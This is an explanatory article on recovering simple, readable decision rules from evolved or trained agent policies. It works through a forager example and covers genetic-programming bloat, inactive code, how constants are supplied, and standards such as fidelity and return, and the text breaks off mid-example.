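# Recovering simple decision rules from complex evolved or learned agent policies

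## Policies, their behaviour, and what counts as a simple rule

In artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a simulated animal looking for food, a program playing a video game or a controller landing a spacecraft. Its policy is the rule that turns what it observes, and in some cases what it remembers, into an action. Researchers seldom write policies by hand. They evolve or train them, and the result is usually far more complex than the behaviour it produces. A program of several dozen operations or a network with thousands of weights may do no more than "move if the food is near enough". Recovering the simple rule means finding a short, readable description of what the policy does and checking that the description is right. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler,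 Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) lists formal verification of a controller and detection of misaligned behaviour among the uses of readable policies.

A simulated forager will serve as the example. At every time step it receives an observation, here two numbers: its own energy e and the distance d to the nearest food. It takes one of two actions, MOVE or REST, and the simulation gives it a reward, say one point for each item it eats. An episode is one run, from the start until the forager starves or time runs out, and the return is the total reward over the episode. (Many authors multiply later rewards by a discount factor a little below 1, so that a point now counts for more than a point later.)

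Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes the state, the agent's full situation, from the observation, the part of the state that reaches the agent. When the two differ, a policy can benefit from memory of earlier observations. A deterministic policy maps each input to the same action every time, while a stochastic policy gives each action a probability. The forager's policy is deterministic and has no memory, which makes it about the easiest case.

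### How a policy evolves, and how a network learns one

Genetic programming breeds programs in a loop, which Poli, Langdon and McPhee (2008) describe in *A Field Guide to Genetic Programming*. The system generates a population of random programs, runs each one and gives it a fitness score, which for a forager could be its average return over several episodes. It then picks parents, favouring the fitter programs, and makes children from them by crossover or mutation. Crossover copies one parent and replaces a randomly chosen piece of the copy with a piece of the other parent. Mutation replaces a piece with new random code. The children form the next generation, and the scoring and breeding repeat, typically for ten to fifty generations with at least 500 programs in each. The experimenter specifies the primitives, which are the operations and inputs that programs can be built from, but not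 the form of the solution.

Most systems store a program as a tree. Inputs and constants are the leaves, and each operation is a node whose branches are its arguments, so e+e is a tree of three nodes. Linear genetic programming uses a list of instructions instead. Each instruction reads two registers (named storage locations), applies an operation to their contents and writes the result to a register. The program's answer is the final value in the output register.

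Reinforcement learning usually starts from a neural network, a fixed arrangement of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions. The observation goes in at one end, and a score or a probability for each action comes out at the other. The agent acts and collects rewards, and a learning algorithm adjusts the weights a little at a time so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. Q-learning is one such algorithm. It estimates Q(s,a), the return to expect after taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on, and after each step it applies the update

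Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a))

r is the reward just received, s′ the next state, γ the discount factor and α a small step size; the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′. The bracketed term is the difference between the old estimate and a better-informed one. The policy then takes the action with the highest Q. A deep Q-network (DQN) stores these estimates in a neural network's weights.

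An evolutionary algorithm does not penalise long programs unless the experimenter adds a penalty, and a network keeps the number of weights its designer gave it, however simple its behaviour is.

### One behaviour, many texts

A policy has a text, which is the program or list of weights, and a behaviour, which is the action it takes on each input. In *On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming*, Banzhaf and Bakurov (2024) apply two biological terms to evolved programs: the genotype is the structure on which crossover and mutation act, and the phenotype is the part of it that determines behaviour. Many genotypes share one phenotype. Banzhaf and Bakurov argue that only the phenotype needs explaining, because the rest of the genotype may help evolution but distracts a reader.

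Hu, Ochoa and Banzhaf (2022), in *Phenotype Search Trajectory Networks for Linear Genetic Programming*, estimated how many programs produce each behaviour in a very small system. Their programs have six instructions, three true-or-false inputs and one true-or-false output. With 200 possible instructions, there are 200⁶ (6.4×10¹³) possible programs but only 256 possible behaviours. In a random sample of a billion programs, almost 109 million computed the constant FALSE, and 17 of the 256 behaviours did not appear. The more instructions a behaviour needed, the fewer programs produced it. In a further sample, about 74% of single random changes to a program did not alter its behaviour.

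Hu and colleagues illustrate the format with a program of three instructions. R1, R2 and R3 hold the inputs, R0 holds the output, and R0 and R4 start out as FALSE:

```
R4 = R2 AND R3
R0 = R1 OR R4
R0 = R3 AND R0
```

Deleting any one line changes the behaviour, so the program contains no inactive code (code that makes no difference when removed). It is still longer than it needs to be, but removing inactive code cannot shorten it. The last line already requires R3 to be true, and when R3 is true, "R2 AND R3" is just R2. Two lines are therefore enough: R0 = R1 OR R2, then R0 = R3 AND R0. The output is true when R3 and at least one of the other inputs are true.

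Many different texts can also specify the same behaviour when the policy is a network. For example, doubling every weight and constant in the last layer of a network that picks its highest-scoring action changes those numbers without changing any of its choices. The goal is to find the shortest human-readable text that produces the right behaviour.

### The forager's rule, reduced

Suppose the forager's programs can use e and d (neither ever negative), the actions MOVE and REST, and the operations +, −, ×, IFGT and protected division. IFGT(a,b,x,y) means "if a exceeds b then x, else y". Protected division, written ÷ here, is ordinary division except that it returns 1 when the denominator is zero. Crossover will eventually produce a zero denominator, and this rule keeps the program from crashing. Returning 1 is the common convention, and Poli and colleagues point out that it is convenient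 because x÷x always gives the constant 1, just as x−x gives 0.

Evolution delivers this rule:

IFGT((e+e)×(d÷d), d−(e−e), MOVE, IFGT(d−d, d÷d, MOVE, REST))

It has 23 nodes: the outer IFGT, seven in its first argument, five in its second, one for MOVE and nine in the inner IFGT. Three steps reduce it.

1. For any d above zero, d÷d is 1, and protected division makes it 1 at zero as well. Multiplying by 1 changes nothing, so (e+e)×(d÷d) becomes e+e. That leaves 19 nodes.
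2. Since e−e is 0, d−(e−e) becomes d. That leaves 15.
3. In the inner IFGT, d−d is 0 and d÷d is 1. Zero never exceeds one, so the inner IFGT always gives REST and its MOVE is unreachable. Nine nodes become the single node REST, which leaves 7.

The result is IFGT(e+e, d, MOVE, REST), or "move if d is less than 2e". At exactly d = 2e the forager rests, as it did under the long rule. No shorter program behaves the same way. Every operation here takes two or four arguments, so the next size down from this program's seven nodes is five, and a five-node IFGT can only compare bare inputs such as e and d. The program adds e to itself because the number 2 is not among the primitives.

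Step 1 depends on how the system handles division by zero. If protected division returned 0 for a zero denominator, the long rule would compare 0 with 0 in both its outer and inner tests at d = 0, fail both, and rest. The short rule moves there whenever the forager has any energy. Cancelling d÷d would then produce a rule that is wrong only at d = 0, where the forager has reached its food.

### Measures of size, and why they fall short

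People usually measure the simplicity of an evolved tree by counting its nodes. For decision trees, in which a series of yes-or-no tests leads to an action, they count leaves. For finite-state machines (lists of states, each with an action and a table giving the next state for each observation), they count states, and for code they count operators, lines or bytes. These counts are very easy to compute and work well enough for comparing two versions of the same policy, but they don't measure whether anyone understands it.

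Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, asked people. Their online survey drew 334 responses to questions such as which value a formula gives for certain inputs, or whether it stays bounded as one variable changes. They combined correctness and confidence into a percentage score and fitted a linear model to it:

score = 79.1 − 0.2 × (nodes) − 0.5 × (operations) − 3.4 × (non-arithmetic operations) − 4.5 × (non-arithmetic operations nested directly in one another)

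Length alone has little effect on the score in this model. A nine-node formula with four additions scores 75.3, while sin(cos(x)), with three nodes, scores 66.2. The model was fitted to only 73 data points and explains roughly half of the variation in the scores, so its exact coefficients are not very reliable, but the difference between 0.2 and 4.5 is large.

Whether a decision tree counts as simple also depends on what the reader is trying to do. Kohler and colleagues distinguish working out the action for one situation from reading through the whole policy. Anyone can follow the ten tests that lead to an action in a balanced tree with 1,024 leaves, but hardly anyone will read the whole tree. They therefore rewrite every policy as a plain sequence of elementary operations, then measure computing time per action as a stand-in for the first task and size in bytes for the second. Without that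 rewriting, policies of the same type but very different sizes had almost the same measurements. They also state that the field has no agreed metric of interpretability.

A small tree can also be obscure because its inputs have no stated meaning. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) fitted trees to policies for the video game Ms. Pac-Man, using as inputs 16 numbers that a network had extracted from the screen. One path through a tree leads to action 7 if F13 is above 0.81, F7 is at most 1.97 and F11 is at most 20.08. This rule is trivial to follow, but nobody has said what F13 stands for, and Qian and colleagues acknowledge that these features are opaque. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) use leaf count as their measure but concede that a larger tree may be easier to read than a smaller one if its tests concern things people recognise.

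*Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (2023) proposes using language models to score how easy policies written as programs are to understand. One model describes the program in ordinary language, and a second rebuilds it from the description alone. The score is the similarity between the rebuilt program and the original. Deliberately obfuscated programs scored lower, as they should. The test is easy to run, but a person may still struggle to understand a program that one model can convey to another.

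### Three standards for a recovered rule

A short rule also has to be the right rule, and researchers mean different things by that.

The strictest standard requires the rule and the policy to choose the same action on every possible input. The forager's seven-node rule meets this standard, as an algebraic proof shows.

A weaker standard requires identical behaviour only in the situations the agent meets. Suppose that food is never more than 10 units away and the forager's energy never falls below 6. Then 2e is always at least 12, so the test always succeeds and the forager never rests. The one-node rule MOVE therefore matches the policy in every situation that arises, but it could fail if the food were 20 units away. Researchers usually report how close a rule comes to this standard as its fidelity, the share of situations in which the rule and the policy choose the same action.

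Requiring only equal return puts the weakest constraint on the rule's individual choices. Suppose food drifts about, so that a forager that waits for food between 2e and 3e away eats just as often as one that walks to it. The rule "Move if d is less than 3e" then earns the same return as the evolved rule, even though the two choose differently when food is between 2e and 3e away.

A rule that matches the policy everywhere also matches it in the situations the policy meets, and a rule that matches it there earns the same return from the same starting conditions. Neither inference works in reverse. Imperfect fidelity guarantees very little about return, because one wrong action can take the agent into situations the policy never visited. Qian and colleagues tested simple rules against a DQN policy for LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing. A decision tree agreed with the policy on 78.0%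 of states and earned 45.6% of its return. A logistic regression, which scores each action by a weighted sum of the inputs, agreed on 73.0% and earned 198.4%. They conclude that return should be the main measure and fidelity a secondary one. That makes sense if the goal is a usable controller, but not if it is to understand the original policy. The logistic regression earned about twice the policy's return, so it must behave differently, probably by leaving out some of the policy's mistakes.

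One method can also mix standards. Ringer and Tokic merge two neighbouring leaves whenever both give the same action, which leaves every choice unchanged. They also prune branches, and their most elaborate procedure keeps a cut if the return stays above a set threshold. This can change choices, so the finished tree has only the weaker guarantee.

Banzhaf and Bakurov call a simplification exact when the behaviour stays the same, but their procedure compares parts of a program by their outputs on the training data. Two parts that agree on all of that data could still differ on other inputs. Replacing d÷d with 1 in the forager's rule needs no training data, because it follows from the definition of the operation.

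## Why evolved programs grow longer than their behaviour needs

In genetic programming, programs usually grow during a run, often even after their fitness has stopped improving. Researchers call growth without a matching gain in fitness "bloat". Fitness depends only on behaviour, so selection does not remove the 16 surplus nodes in the forager's long rule. This explains how surplus code survives, but not why a population keeps adding it. Researchers have proposed several explanations for that growth.

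### A very long run

In *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, Langdon (2017) kept logic programs evolving for thousands of generations after they had solved the six-input multiplexer task. Two of the six true-or-false inputs act as an address, and the program must output whichever of the other four the address points to. A program's fitness is the number of the 64 possible input combinations it gets right. The programs were trees built from the inputs and the operations AND, OR, NAND and NOR (the last two are AND and OR with the answer reversed). Each population held 500 trees, and each parent was the fittest of seven trees drawn at random. The system made every child by crossover at random points, without mutation, and gave no bonus for small size.

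Langdon allowed 10,000 generations but stopped a run as soon as a tree reached a million nodes. Every run with a population of 500 ended that way, the first after 5,355 generations. In that run, all 500 trees solved the task for the first time in generation 312, and the trees kept growing afterwards. A typical tree from generation 400 had 15,495 nodes, of which 111 affected its output. By generation 4,000 the trees ranged from 843 to 328,723 nodes, but the parts that affected their output all lay within the same 721 positions around the root and had changed very little.

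Most of the other code sat underneath constants, subtrees that give the same output in all 64 cases. If one side of an AND is always FALSE, the result is FALSE whatever the other side contains. Evolution can make a constant directly by combining an input with its own negation. In large trees, constants also arise as information is gradually lost, which Langdon measured in bits. An input carries 64 bits over the 64 cases, the AND of two different inputs carries 51.92, and further combinations usually carry less, so after enough layers the output may be constant.

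### Inactive code shields working code

The inner IFGT in the forager's long rule contains a MOVE that the program can never reach. Replacing that MOVE with a subtree of 100 nodes lengthens the rule to 122 nodes without changing the forager's behaviour. If crossover picks a node at random, the chance that it picks one of the 22 nodes outside the unreachable part falls from 96% to 18%. The longer rule's children are therefore more likely to behave as it does, and they also inherit the unreachable code. *A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions* (2012) calls this the replication accuracy theory.

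Langdon's trees had this kind of protection. In the 500 generations after the population first solved the task, for 99.6% of children, crossover changed only code beneath a constant. Of these roughly 498 children per generation, an average of 1.9 failed at least one case. Crossover elsewhere in the tree produced about two children per generation, of which an average of 0.8 failed. So crossover did damage roughly 0.4% of the time beneath a constant and 40% elsewhere. The protection is imperfect because changing the code beneath a constant can occasionally make its value vary.

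Ratle and Sebag, in *Avoiding the Bloat with Stochastic Grammar-based Genetic Programming*, cite an earlier observation that genetic programming performed significantly worse when experimenters removed the inactive code in every generation.

### Small pieces come out, larger ones go in

Crossover may also add more inactive code than it removes. According to *A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability*, inactive code tends to lie low in the tree, in smaller than average subtrees, so a crossover that removes only inactive code usually removes a small piece. The piece it inserts can be any size, because nothing in that position affects the output. Harmless crossovers therefore enlarge the tree on average, and their children are the ones that go on to reproduce. *Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming* (2013) makes the related argument that changes deep in a tree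 do less harm, which favours trees with more deep places to change.

Langdon found that harmful crossovers tended to remove code, but this bias was weak. Of 6,695 children that scored worse than their parents, just over half were smaller than the parent that supplied their root, 30% were larger and 19% were the same size. The size of that parent mattered far more. In 90% of cases it was smaller than the population average, usually by much more than the crossover had removed. The inactive code in these trees was not confined to small subtrees either, since some subtrees beneath constants contained hundreds of thousands of nodes.

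### Long versions outnumber short ones

The shortest way to write the forager's energy is e, a single node. No three-node program gives the same value, but at least 18 five-node programs do, among them e+(d−d), e×(d÷d) and (e+d)−d. Each of these can be lengthened again in the same way, so there is no limit to how long a program for a given behaviour can be. A search that picked at random among all the programs with the right behaviour would therefore nearly always pick a long one.

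Banzhaf and Bakurov describe how selection can turn evolution into a random search through different ways of writing the same behaviour. This happens when a population has stopped finding improvements and mostly finds programs as good as the best so far. It could happen with or without crossover.

The drift may be slow, though. *Bounding Bloat in Genetic Programming* (2018) analyses a simple mutation-only system on two artificial problems. It proves that while the system is looking for a solution, bloat enlarges the trees only by polylogarithmic factors (powers of a logarithm, which grow very slowly). The result has little bearing on growth after the system has found a solution, which is when most of the growth in Langdon's runs occurred.

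### Crossover spreads out the sizes

Crossover produces children that are, on average, the same size as their parents, but individual children vary widely. Two 20-node parents that exchange pieces might produce one child of 5 nodes and another of 35. If no five-node program can do the task well, selection removes the small child and the next generation descends from the large one. Banzhaf and Bakurov summarise a model of this process by Dignum and Poli. In the model, when all programs are equally fit, repeated crossover at random points yields a disproportionate number of short programs. If no program below a minimum size is reasonably fit, selection keeps discarding the short ones, so the average size rises.

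In Langdon's data, failing children came mostly from small parents and were themselves smaller than average. They never reproduced, and over thousands of generations their removal was enough to keep the programs in the population growing longer. Small parents produced more failures because working code took up a larger share of them, leaving less padding for crossover to hit. In these runs, the protection that padding gave against crossover and the removal of small programs were therefore parts of the same process.

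A theoretical formula for the tree sizes that crossover should produce without selection predicted the most common size and the extremes reasonably well, but groups of trees were more alike in size than it predicted. Langdon interprets this as a sign that even very weak selection was still affecting the population.

### What stops the growth

Langdon also worked out why bloat might end without a size cap. Suppose a population has N trees, each with S nodes, of which c do useful work. A crossover hits working code with probability c/S, so each generation has about N×c/S hits. Once S exceeds N×c, there is less than one hit per generation. Nearly every child then solves the task, selection has no differences to act on, and tree size varies at random. If the trees shrink far enough, crossover starts to damage them again, small trees fail more often than large ones, and growth resumes. In a population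 of 500, a single failing tree affects about 14 of the 1,000 parent choices. With an average of 497 working nodes, the balance should lie near 500 × 497, or 248,500 nodes per tree.

To test the idea, Langdon ran ten populations of only 50 trees for 100,000 generations with no size limit. He expected a limit of about 25,000 nodes. The largest trees reached between 3.6 million and 115 million nodes, but every run ended with an average size between 0.01% and 6% of its maximum. Across the ten runs, the median of the average tree size was 42,507 nodes. This is the same order of magnitude as the expected limit, but the test is rough because only two of the ten populations solved the task and Langdon did not know how much working code the trees contained.

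### Whether search needs inactive code

If inactive code protects good programs, evolution might depend on it. Ratle and Sebag tested this by removing crossover. Their system uses a grammar that lists the ways to build an expression, such as an operation with two arguments or a single variable, and gives each option a weight. In every generation, the system writes 500 programs from scratch, choosing options in proportion to their weights. It then slightly raises the weights of options that appear in the two best programs and lowers those in the two worst. No code passes from parent to child, so inactive code has nothing to protect. Ratle and Sebag reasoned that if inactive code helps search in some other way, either it should still appear or the results should be worse without it.

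The task was to rediscover the formula for how far a spring and a damper, mounted side by side, move under a constant force:

u(t) = (F/K) × (1 − e^(−Kt/C))

F is the force, K is the stiffness of the spring, C is the viscosity of the damper, t is the time, and e here is the base of natural logarithms. Ratle and Sebag gave each method 20 runs of two million fitness evaluations. Under standard genetic programming, the average program shrank at first and then grew exponentially until the end, while under the grammar it stayed almost the same size. The best version of the grammar system, which kept separate weights for each level of the tree, found the formula in 5 of its 20 runs. Standard genetic programming never found it.

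So a search can succeed without growth in inactive code. The comparison does not show that crossover-based evolution could do without this growth, because the grammar had the further advantage of excluding expressions with inconsistent physical units. Ratle and Sebag also tested only one problem. The best program from standard genetic programming was very small, even though most of its population was very large, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to read evolved programs.

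Pressure for small programs can also hinder the search. *Destructiveness of Lexicographic Parsimony Pressure and Alleviation by a Concatenation Crossover* (2018) constructs a problem in which fitness improves only after several additions to the program, none of which helps alone. Without the pressure, a search can drift through larger programs until it finds one with all the additions. A rule that prefers the smaller of two equally fit programs keeps selecting against programs that have only some of them.

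### Stevenson's foraging ecosystem

Stevenson (2023), in *The Struggle for Existence*, studied program growth among simulated foragers with no fitness score at all. The agents live on a grid where food regrows at a constant rate. They die when their energy runs out and reproduce when they have enough energy and a free cell nearby, so programs spread only if their owners eat and breed. A program is a string of up to 27 instructions, and there are six kinds:

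- U, D, L and R look up, down, left and right, and store the location of the best food seen so far.
- M moves to the stored location, or at random if there is none, and eats what is there.
- X reproduces, if conditions allow.

Each agent can carry out one to six instructions per turn, depending on the experiment, and resumes where it stopped on the next turn. Each simulation started with 400 random programs, and most ran for 10,000 or 50,000 generations. A child's program is a copy of its parent's, occasionally with one instruction changed, added or deleted. There is no crossover, so explanations of bloat that depend on crossover cannot apply.

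Some of the evolved rules are easy to decode. An agent with six instructions per turn can run UDLRMX, which looks in all four directions, moves to the best food and reproduces. The order of the four looks doesn't affect behaviour, so 24 different strings express the same rule. *Towards Eusociality Using an Inverse Agent Based Model* (Stevenson, 2022) also describes two coexisting programs with three instructions per turn. RMXURM moves right and reproduces on one turn, then moves up or right on the next, whichever offers more food, so its agents travel east-north-east across the grid. DMXLRM moves down and reproduces, then moves left or right, so its agents head broadly south. A single mutation later changed DMXLRM's left-or-right choice to left-or-down, and the new program, whose agents travelled south-south-west, displaced RMXURM.

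The time limit worked against bloat. Carrying out a useless instruction used up part of an agent's turn, so competitors without that instruction drove out programs that executed it. Programs still grew longer in two situations, for opposite reasons.

When agents executed one instruction per turn and each birth carried a penalty, the winning programs were an X (reproduce) followed by Ms (move). They grew steadily, and in one run the fittest reached 26 instructions, nearly filling the memory. Each additional M made a program fitter, and longer versions displaced shorter ones. An agent eats only when it moves, and it spends a third of its turns on reproduction under XMM but only one turn in 26 under the 26-instruction version. The added Ms therefore affect behaviour, since deleting even one would change how often the agent breeds.

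Real bloat appeared when reproduction required no resources and always succeeded if there was room. The population became so crowded that agents died within their first turn and never reached their later instructions. In a representative run with two instructions per turn, the program XM dominated for 20,000 generations before longer programs that began with the same two instructions replaced it. Stevenson suspected that the extra instructions protected the first two from mutation, because each newborn had a fixed chance of one mutation however long its program was. A change or deletion always hits a used instruction in XM, but does so only 2 times in 27 in a 27-instruction program.

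To test the protection explanation, Stevenson gave every instruction its own chance of mutating, so that extra length no longer shielded the first two. Long programs then lost their advantage. This is the cleanest evidence for the explanation, because only the protection changed. It also counts against the idea that long programs took over in this system simply because there are more possible long programs than short ones. However, Stevenson shows only one representative run of the comparison.

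### Complexity that the task requires

The string of Ms shows that length can be useful, and this is also true of more elaborate policies. In *Computational evolution of decision-making strategies*, Kvam, Cesario and colleagues (2015) varied the difficulty of a task, without penalising size, and measured how much complexity evolved. Each agent received a stream of paired bits and had to decide which of two sources was producing them. Each bit pointed to the right source 90% of the time in the easiest version and 60% in the hardest. The agent could receive up to 100 pairs, but had to wait for between 10 and 50 of them before answering. Its fitness was the number of correct answers in 100 trials.

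The agents were networks of 16 on-off nodes joined by logic gates, and Kvam and colleagues measured their size by the number of connections between nodes. They evolved 100 populations for 10,000 generations in each of 63 combinations of difficulty and waiting time. With a wait of 40 steps, the networks started with 25 to 30 connections. Networks for easy tasks shrank to between 15 and 20 connections, those for medium tasks ended at about their starting size, and those for the hardest tasks approached 35 and were still growing.

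On easy tasks, an agent's answer depended mostly on the last few inputs, which is close to a rule of repeating the most recent one. On hard tasks, the answers reflected a much longer history, as if the agents were adding up evidence. A simplification that kept only the latest input would capture most of the easy-task policy but lose the hard-task policy's use of earlier inputs.

Kvam and colleagues suggest that the easy-task networks shrank because every working connection is another part that a mutation can break. If so, mutation can favour extra inactive code and fewer working parts at the same time. However, they measured only the network. The genomes that encode it have long non-coding stretches between genes, so an agent with a small network could still have a very long genome. They also did not establish the fewest connections each task needs, so even the small networks may have had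 more than necessary.

### When a language model writes the edits

In some recent systems, a language model replaces random mutation and crossover. It receives a program and information such as the program's score, then writes a revised version. A search procedure selects which versions to develop further. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents EvoTrace, a dataset of 121 runs of such systems. The dataset covers four search systems, five language models and 16 tasks, with 100 rounds of search per run. Six tasks are mathematical, such as packing circles, and ten come from programming contests. The programs solve optimisation problems and are not agent policies, so the findings apply to policies only by analogy.

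The programs grew modestly. On the mathematics tasks, the best final program had a median of 1.33 times as many lines as the starting program and 1.70 times as many hard-coded numbers. On the contest tasks, where the starting programs were already large, both ratios were about 1.0. Langdon's trees grew far more, but the two cases are hard to compare because a language model can tidy code deliberately and 100 rounds is short compared with Langdon's runs.

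In the median run, about 30% of added lines were identical to lines that an earlier edit in the same lineage had deleted, typically about five rounds before. This share rose over time in 118 of the 121 runs. Stock phrases recur in any code, so an identical line is not always a revived idea, but the rise suggests that the searches increasingly revisited earlier ideas.

Pelleriti and colleagues also used a language model to sort the edits into nine types. Adjusting numerical settings was the most common type, but changes to efficiency or overall design were more likely to raise the score. Edits that brought in outside software were the most likely to raise it, but there were only 104 of them, and the model's labels for this type agreed poorly with human checkers' labels.

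The exact text of a successful program turned out to be largely accidental. For each of 36 moments when a run had found a new best program, Pelleriti and colleagues sent the same prompt to a language model ten times. The replies almost never reproduced the original program, but they typically reached about 76% of its score.

They then asked how much of the progress on mathematics tasks came from better constants. They took 36 programs from the middle of runs, had a language model pick out the adjustable numbers (usually about six), and let an automatic optimiser try 24 settings without altering the program's structure. Scores improved for 22 programs, stayed the same for 8 and fell for 6. For 15 of the programs, they also compared the tuned score with the full run's best score, and tuning matched or beat it in 13 cases. The largest difference was between 0.521 for the full run and 0.886 for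 the tuned mid-run program. The sample is small, but for most of these 15 programs, the later rounds of evolution achieved no more than briefly tuning the constants did.

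## How the available operations shape constants and structure

A policy can contain only the numbers and forms that its primitives can build. The forager's programs start with no numerical constants, so evolution must build every number from expressions such as d÷d and d−d. Some rules therefore need far more code than others, and evolution finds the shorter ones more easily.

### What a threshold costs

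The forager's rule compares d with 2e, which takes 3 nodes as e+e. A threshold of 2.5e takes 11:

(e+e)+e÷((e+e)÷e)

The inner part, (e+e)÷e, equals 2, so the program adds half of e to e+e, giving 2.5e. Comparing 5e with 2d would give the same behaviour but use no fewer nodes. Written as e+e+e+e+e and d+d, the two sides have 12 nodes in total, the same as the long expression and d.

| The forager moves if | Test in the program | Nodes in the whole rule |
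|---|---|---|
| d < e | e > d | 5 |
| d < 2e | e+e > d | 7 |
| d < 0.5e | e > d+d | 7 |
| d < 3e | e+e+e > d | 9 |
| d < 1.5e | e+e+e > d+d | 11 |
| d < 2.5e | (e+e)+e÷((e+e)÷e) > d | 15 |

Suppose the forager would do best with a threshold of 2.4e. A search that has found 2e can reach 3e by replacing one e with e+e. To reach 2.5e, it must either replace one e with a particular nine-node piece or go through intermediate programs that may score worse, so it will probably settle on 2e.

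Fixed distances cost even more. To move whenever food is within 10 units, the program has to build the number 10, for example as 5 × 2, which takes 17 nodes:

((d+d+d+d+d)÷d)×((d+d)÷d)

These primitives favour rules in which the distance grows with energy, even if a fixed distance would work better.

A constant in an evolved rule may therefore reflect either the task or the available operations. For the forager, the experimenter can test this by replacing the threshold 2e with other values and measuring the return. If the return peaks near 2e, the task favours that ratio. If 2.4e gives a higher return, 2e probably evolved because it was easy to express with those operations.

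### Ways of supplying constants

The usual remedy is the ephemeral random constant, a special symbol added to the primitives. Whenever the system picks this symbol while building a tree, it replaces the symbol with a random number that stays fixed for the rest of the run. Poli and colleagues advise drawing from a range of roughly the right magnitude, although in theory arithmetic can build large numbers from small ones.

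The range from which random constants are drawn can decide whether a run succeeds. In *Challenges with Verification, Repeatability, and Meaningful Comparison in Genetic Programming*, Daida, Ampy and colleagues had a standard system search for the formula 1+3x+3x²+x³ from 50 of its points. With constants between −1000 and 1000, 3 of 600 runs matched every point to within 0.01, compared with 219 of 600 when only the range was changed, to between −1 and 1. The formula equals (1+x)³, so the only number it needs is 1, which the system can produce as x÷x, and most constants from the wide range could only hinder the search. Daida and colleagues also checked 14 papers from a 1998 conference that fitted data with random constants, and 36% of them did not report the range.

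Selection copies some of these constants and discards others. *Improving Model-based Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression of Small Expressions* (2019) notes that all constants are unique at the start and that the number of different ones is expected to fall over the generations as a result. A constant in the final program may just be the most useful number that happened to come up early.

Mutation can also change constants during the run. Evett and Fernandez, in *Numeric Mutation Improves the Discovery of Numeric Constants in Genetic Programming*, report a statistically significant improvement on a variety of problems. Ryan and Keijzer (2003), in *An Analysis of Diversity of Constants of Genetic Programming*, found that small adjustments worked well. To their surprise, replacing a constant with an entirely new random number worked better on a selection of real-world problems. Ryan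 and Keijzer also found that mutations of constants contributed to the best program far less often as the run went on, according to a summary by Li, Zhou and colleagues in *Investigation of Constant Creation Techniques in the Context of Gene Expression Programming*.

Li and colleagues found a similar decline in gene expression programming, a variant that stores programs as fixed-length strings and decodes them into trees. Their programs could use the numbers 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7. A mutation swapped one of these for another, and the system kept the change only if fitness improved. When they mutated the whole population in each of the first 10 of 1,000 generations, between 31% and 50% of the programs improved, depending on the problem and the type of mutation. When they spread the 10 rounds of mutation over the run, 17% to 26% improved. Mutating only the best program of each generation never helped.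 They conclude that the best programs were already good enough, but with only five numbers available, the test could not show whether a value between those numbers would have worked better.

A third option is to supply no constants and let evolution build them from the inputs, as the forager's programs do. Ferreira (2002), in *Gene Expression Programming*, compared this with using random constants to find the formula 4n⁴+3n³+2n²+n from the first ten terms of its sequence. Evolution found the formula in 24% of 100 runs with random constants and in 98% without them.

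Both sets of runs used the same arithmetic operations, 100 programs and 100 generations, but the runs with constants also had longer strings, of 100 symbols instead of 65, and two additional operators for changing the constants, so evolution had more to search through. The random constants were whole numbers from 0 to 3, so evolution still had to build the 4. The comparison shows that one way of supplying constants did harm on a problem whose coefficients are small whole numbers, but it provides little evidence about a policy that needs a threshold of 2.37. Ferreira recommends leaving random constants out when their type and range are unknown, but adds that some problems cannot be solved without them.

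Ferreira's second problem shows what happens to readability. The target was

y = 4.251a² + ln(a²) + 7.243eᵃ

where e is the base of natural logarithms. Runs without random constants again fitted better on average, although the random constants lay between −1 and 1, a poor starting point for 4.251 and 7.243. The best formula without them explained 99.99% of the variation at 100 new points. It contains ln(a²), but sines, cosines and powers of ten stand in for the other two terms. One factor, 10 raised to the power exp(a−a), is just the number 10, and another, cos(a÷a), is about 0.54. The formula predicts extremely well, but anyone who took its form literally would think the target had waves in it.

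### Fitting the constants separately

Numerical optimisation separates the search for a form from the search for its constants. The tree contains placeholders, and a separate list holds their values (*Benchmarking symbolic regression constant optimization schemes*, 2024). Before scoring a tree, the system runs a standard optimiser to find the best values. Otherwise, a tree with the right form can score badly because its constants are wrong (*Efficient Constant Optimization for Symbolic Regression with GPU-Accelerated Tree-Based Genetic Programming*, 2026), and selection may discard it. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) reports that leaving constants to evolution alone often leads to slow progress and poor values, which fits the gains from brief tuning in the EvoTrace runs.

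*Learning Optimal Control of Synchronization in Networks of Coupled Oscillators* (2016) uses this method to evolve controllers. Each program turns sensor readings s into a control signal u(s,k), where k is its list of constants. The Levenberg–Marquardt least-squares method searches for the values of k that minimise the control cost, and the program's fitness is the cost at those values. Evolution therefore compares program structures using the best constants the optimiser could find for each.

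Under favourable conditions, the constants can be recovered exactly. *Differentiable Genetic Programming* (2016) adjusts each constant according to how the error changes with it. On seven test problems involving π and e, it recovered both the formulas and the constants, with a final error below 10⁻¹⁴. However, those problems had exact targets, and their error varied smoothly with the constants. The forager's return instead changes in jumps. Moving its threshold from 2e to 2.01e may not change any action in an episode, so the return stays flat until a choice flips. An optimiser can still tune such a threshold by comparing the returns at different values, but not by following slopes.

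A fitted constant is usually more informative about the task than a randomly drawn one, but it is only the best value for the expression that contains it. If that expression lacks a term needed for the task, fitting will shift the constants to compensate.

### How operations shape the form

Crossover can put almost any piece of a program in any position, so most systems require every operation to accept any input it might receive. Poli and colleagues call this property closure. It requires that all values have compatible types and that no operation fails at run time. One way to make the types compatible is to replace an "if" that needs a true-or-false test with one that compares two numbers, such as the forager's IFGT. Protected operations prevent run-time failures.

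Protected operations can put special cases into a rule without any visible sign. Consider this version of the forager's rule:

IFGT(e÷d, (e+e)÷e, MOVE, REST)

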